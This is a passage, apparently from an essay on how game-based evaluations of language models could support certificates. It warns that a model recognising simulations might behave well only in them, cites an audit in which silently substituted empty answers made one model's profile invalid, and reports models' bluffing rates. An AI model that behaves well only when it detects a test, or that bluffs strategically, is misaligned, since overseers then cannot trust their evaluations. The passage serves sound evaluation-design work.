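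Someone other than the developer should choose the deployments, and only after the researchers have recorded their predictions. Some of the evidence should come from real work, with the clients' permission, because a model that recognises simulations might behave well in all of them. The researchers should also check whether the games predict conduct better than a short simulation of the job. If they don't, the evaluator could skip the games.

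Finally, other people need to be able to check the raw answers. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined their own earlier results and found that a limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing. Their software had silently replaced the empty answers with fixed moves, which made one model's entire profile invalid. They had also misjudged the effect of a new framing, which left Claude Haiku's rate of bluffing near 59% but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8% to at least 65%. A correction can repair such mistakes in a research paper, but if a certificate had relied on the original figures, a developer might already have used it to defeat a claim for damages.
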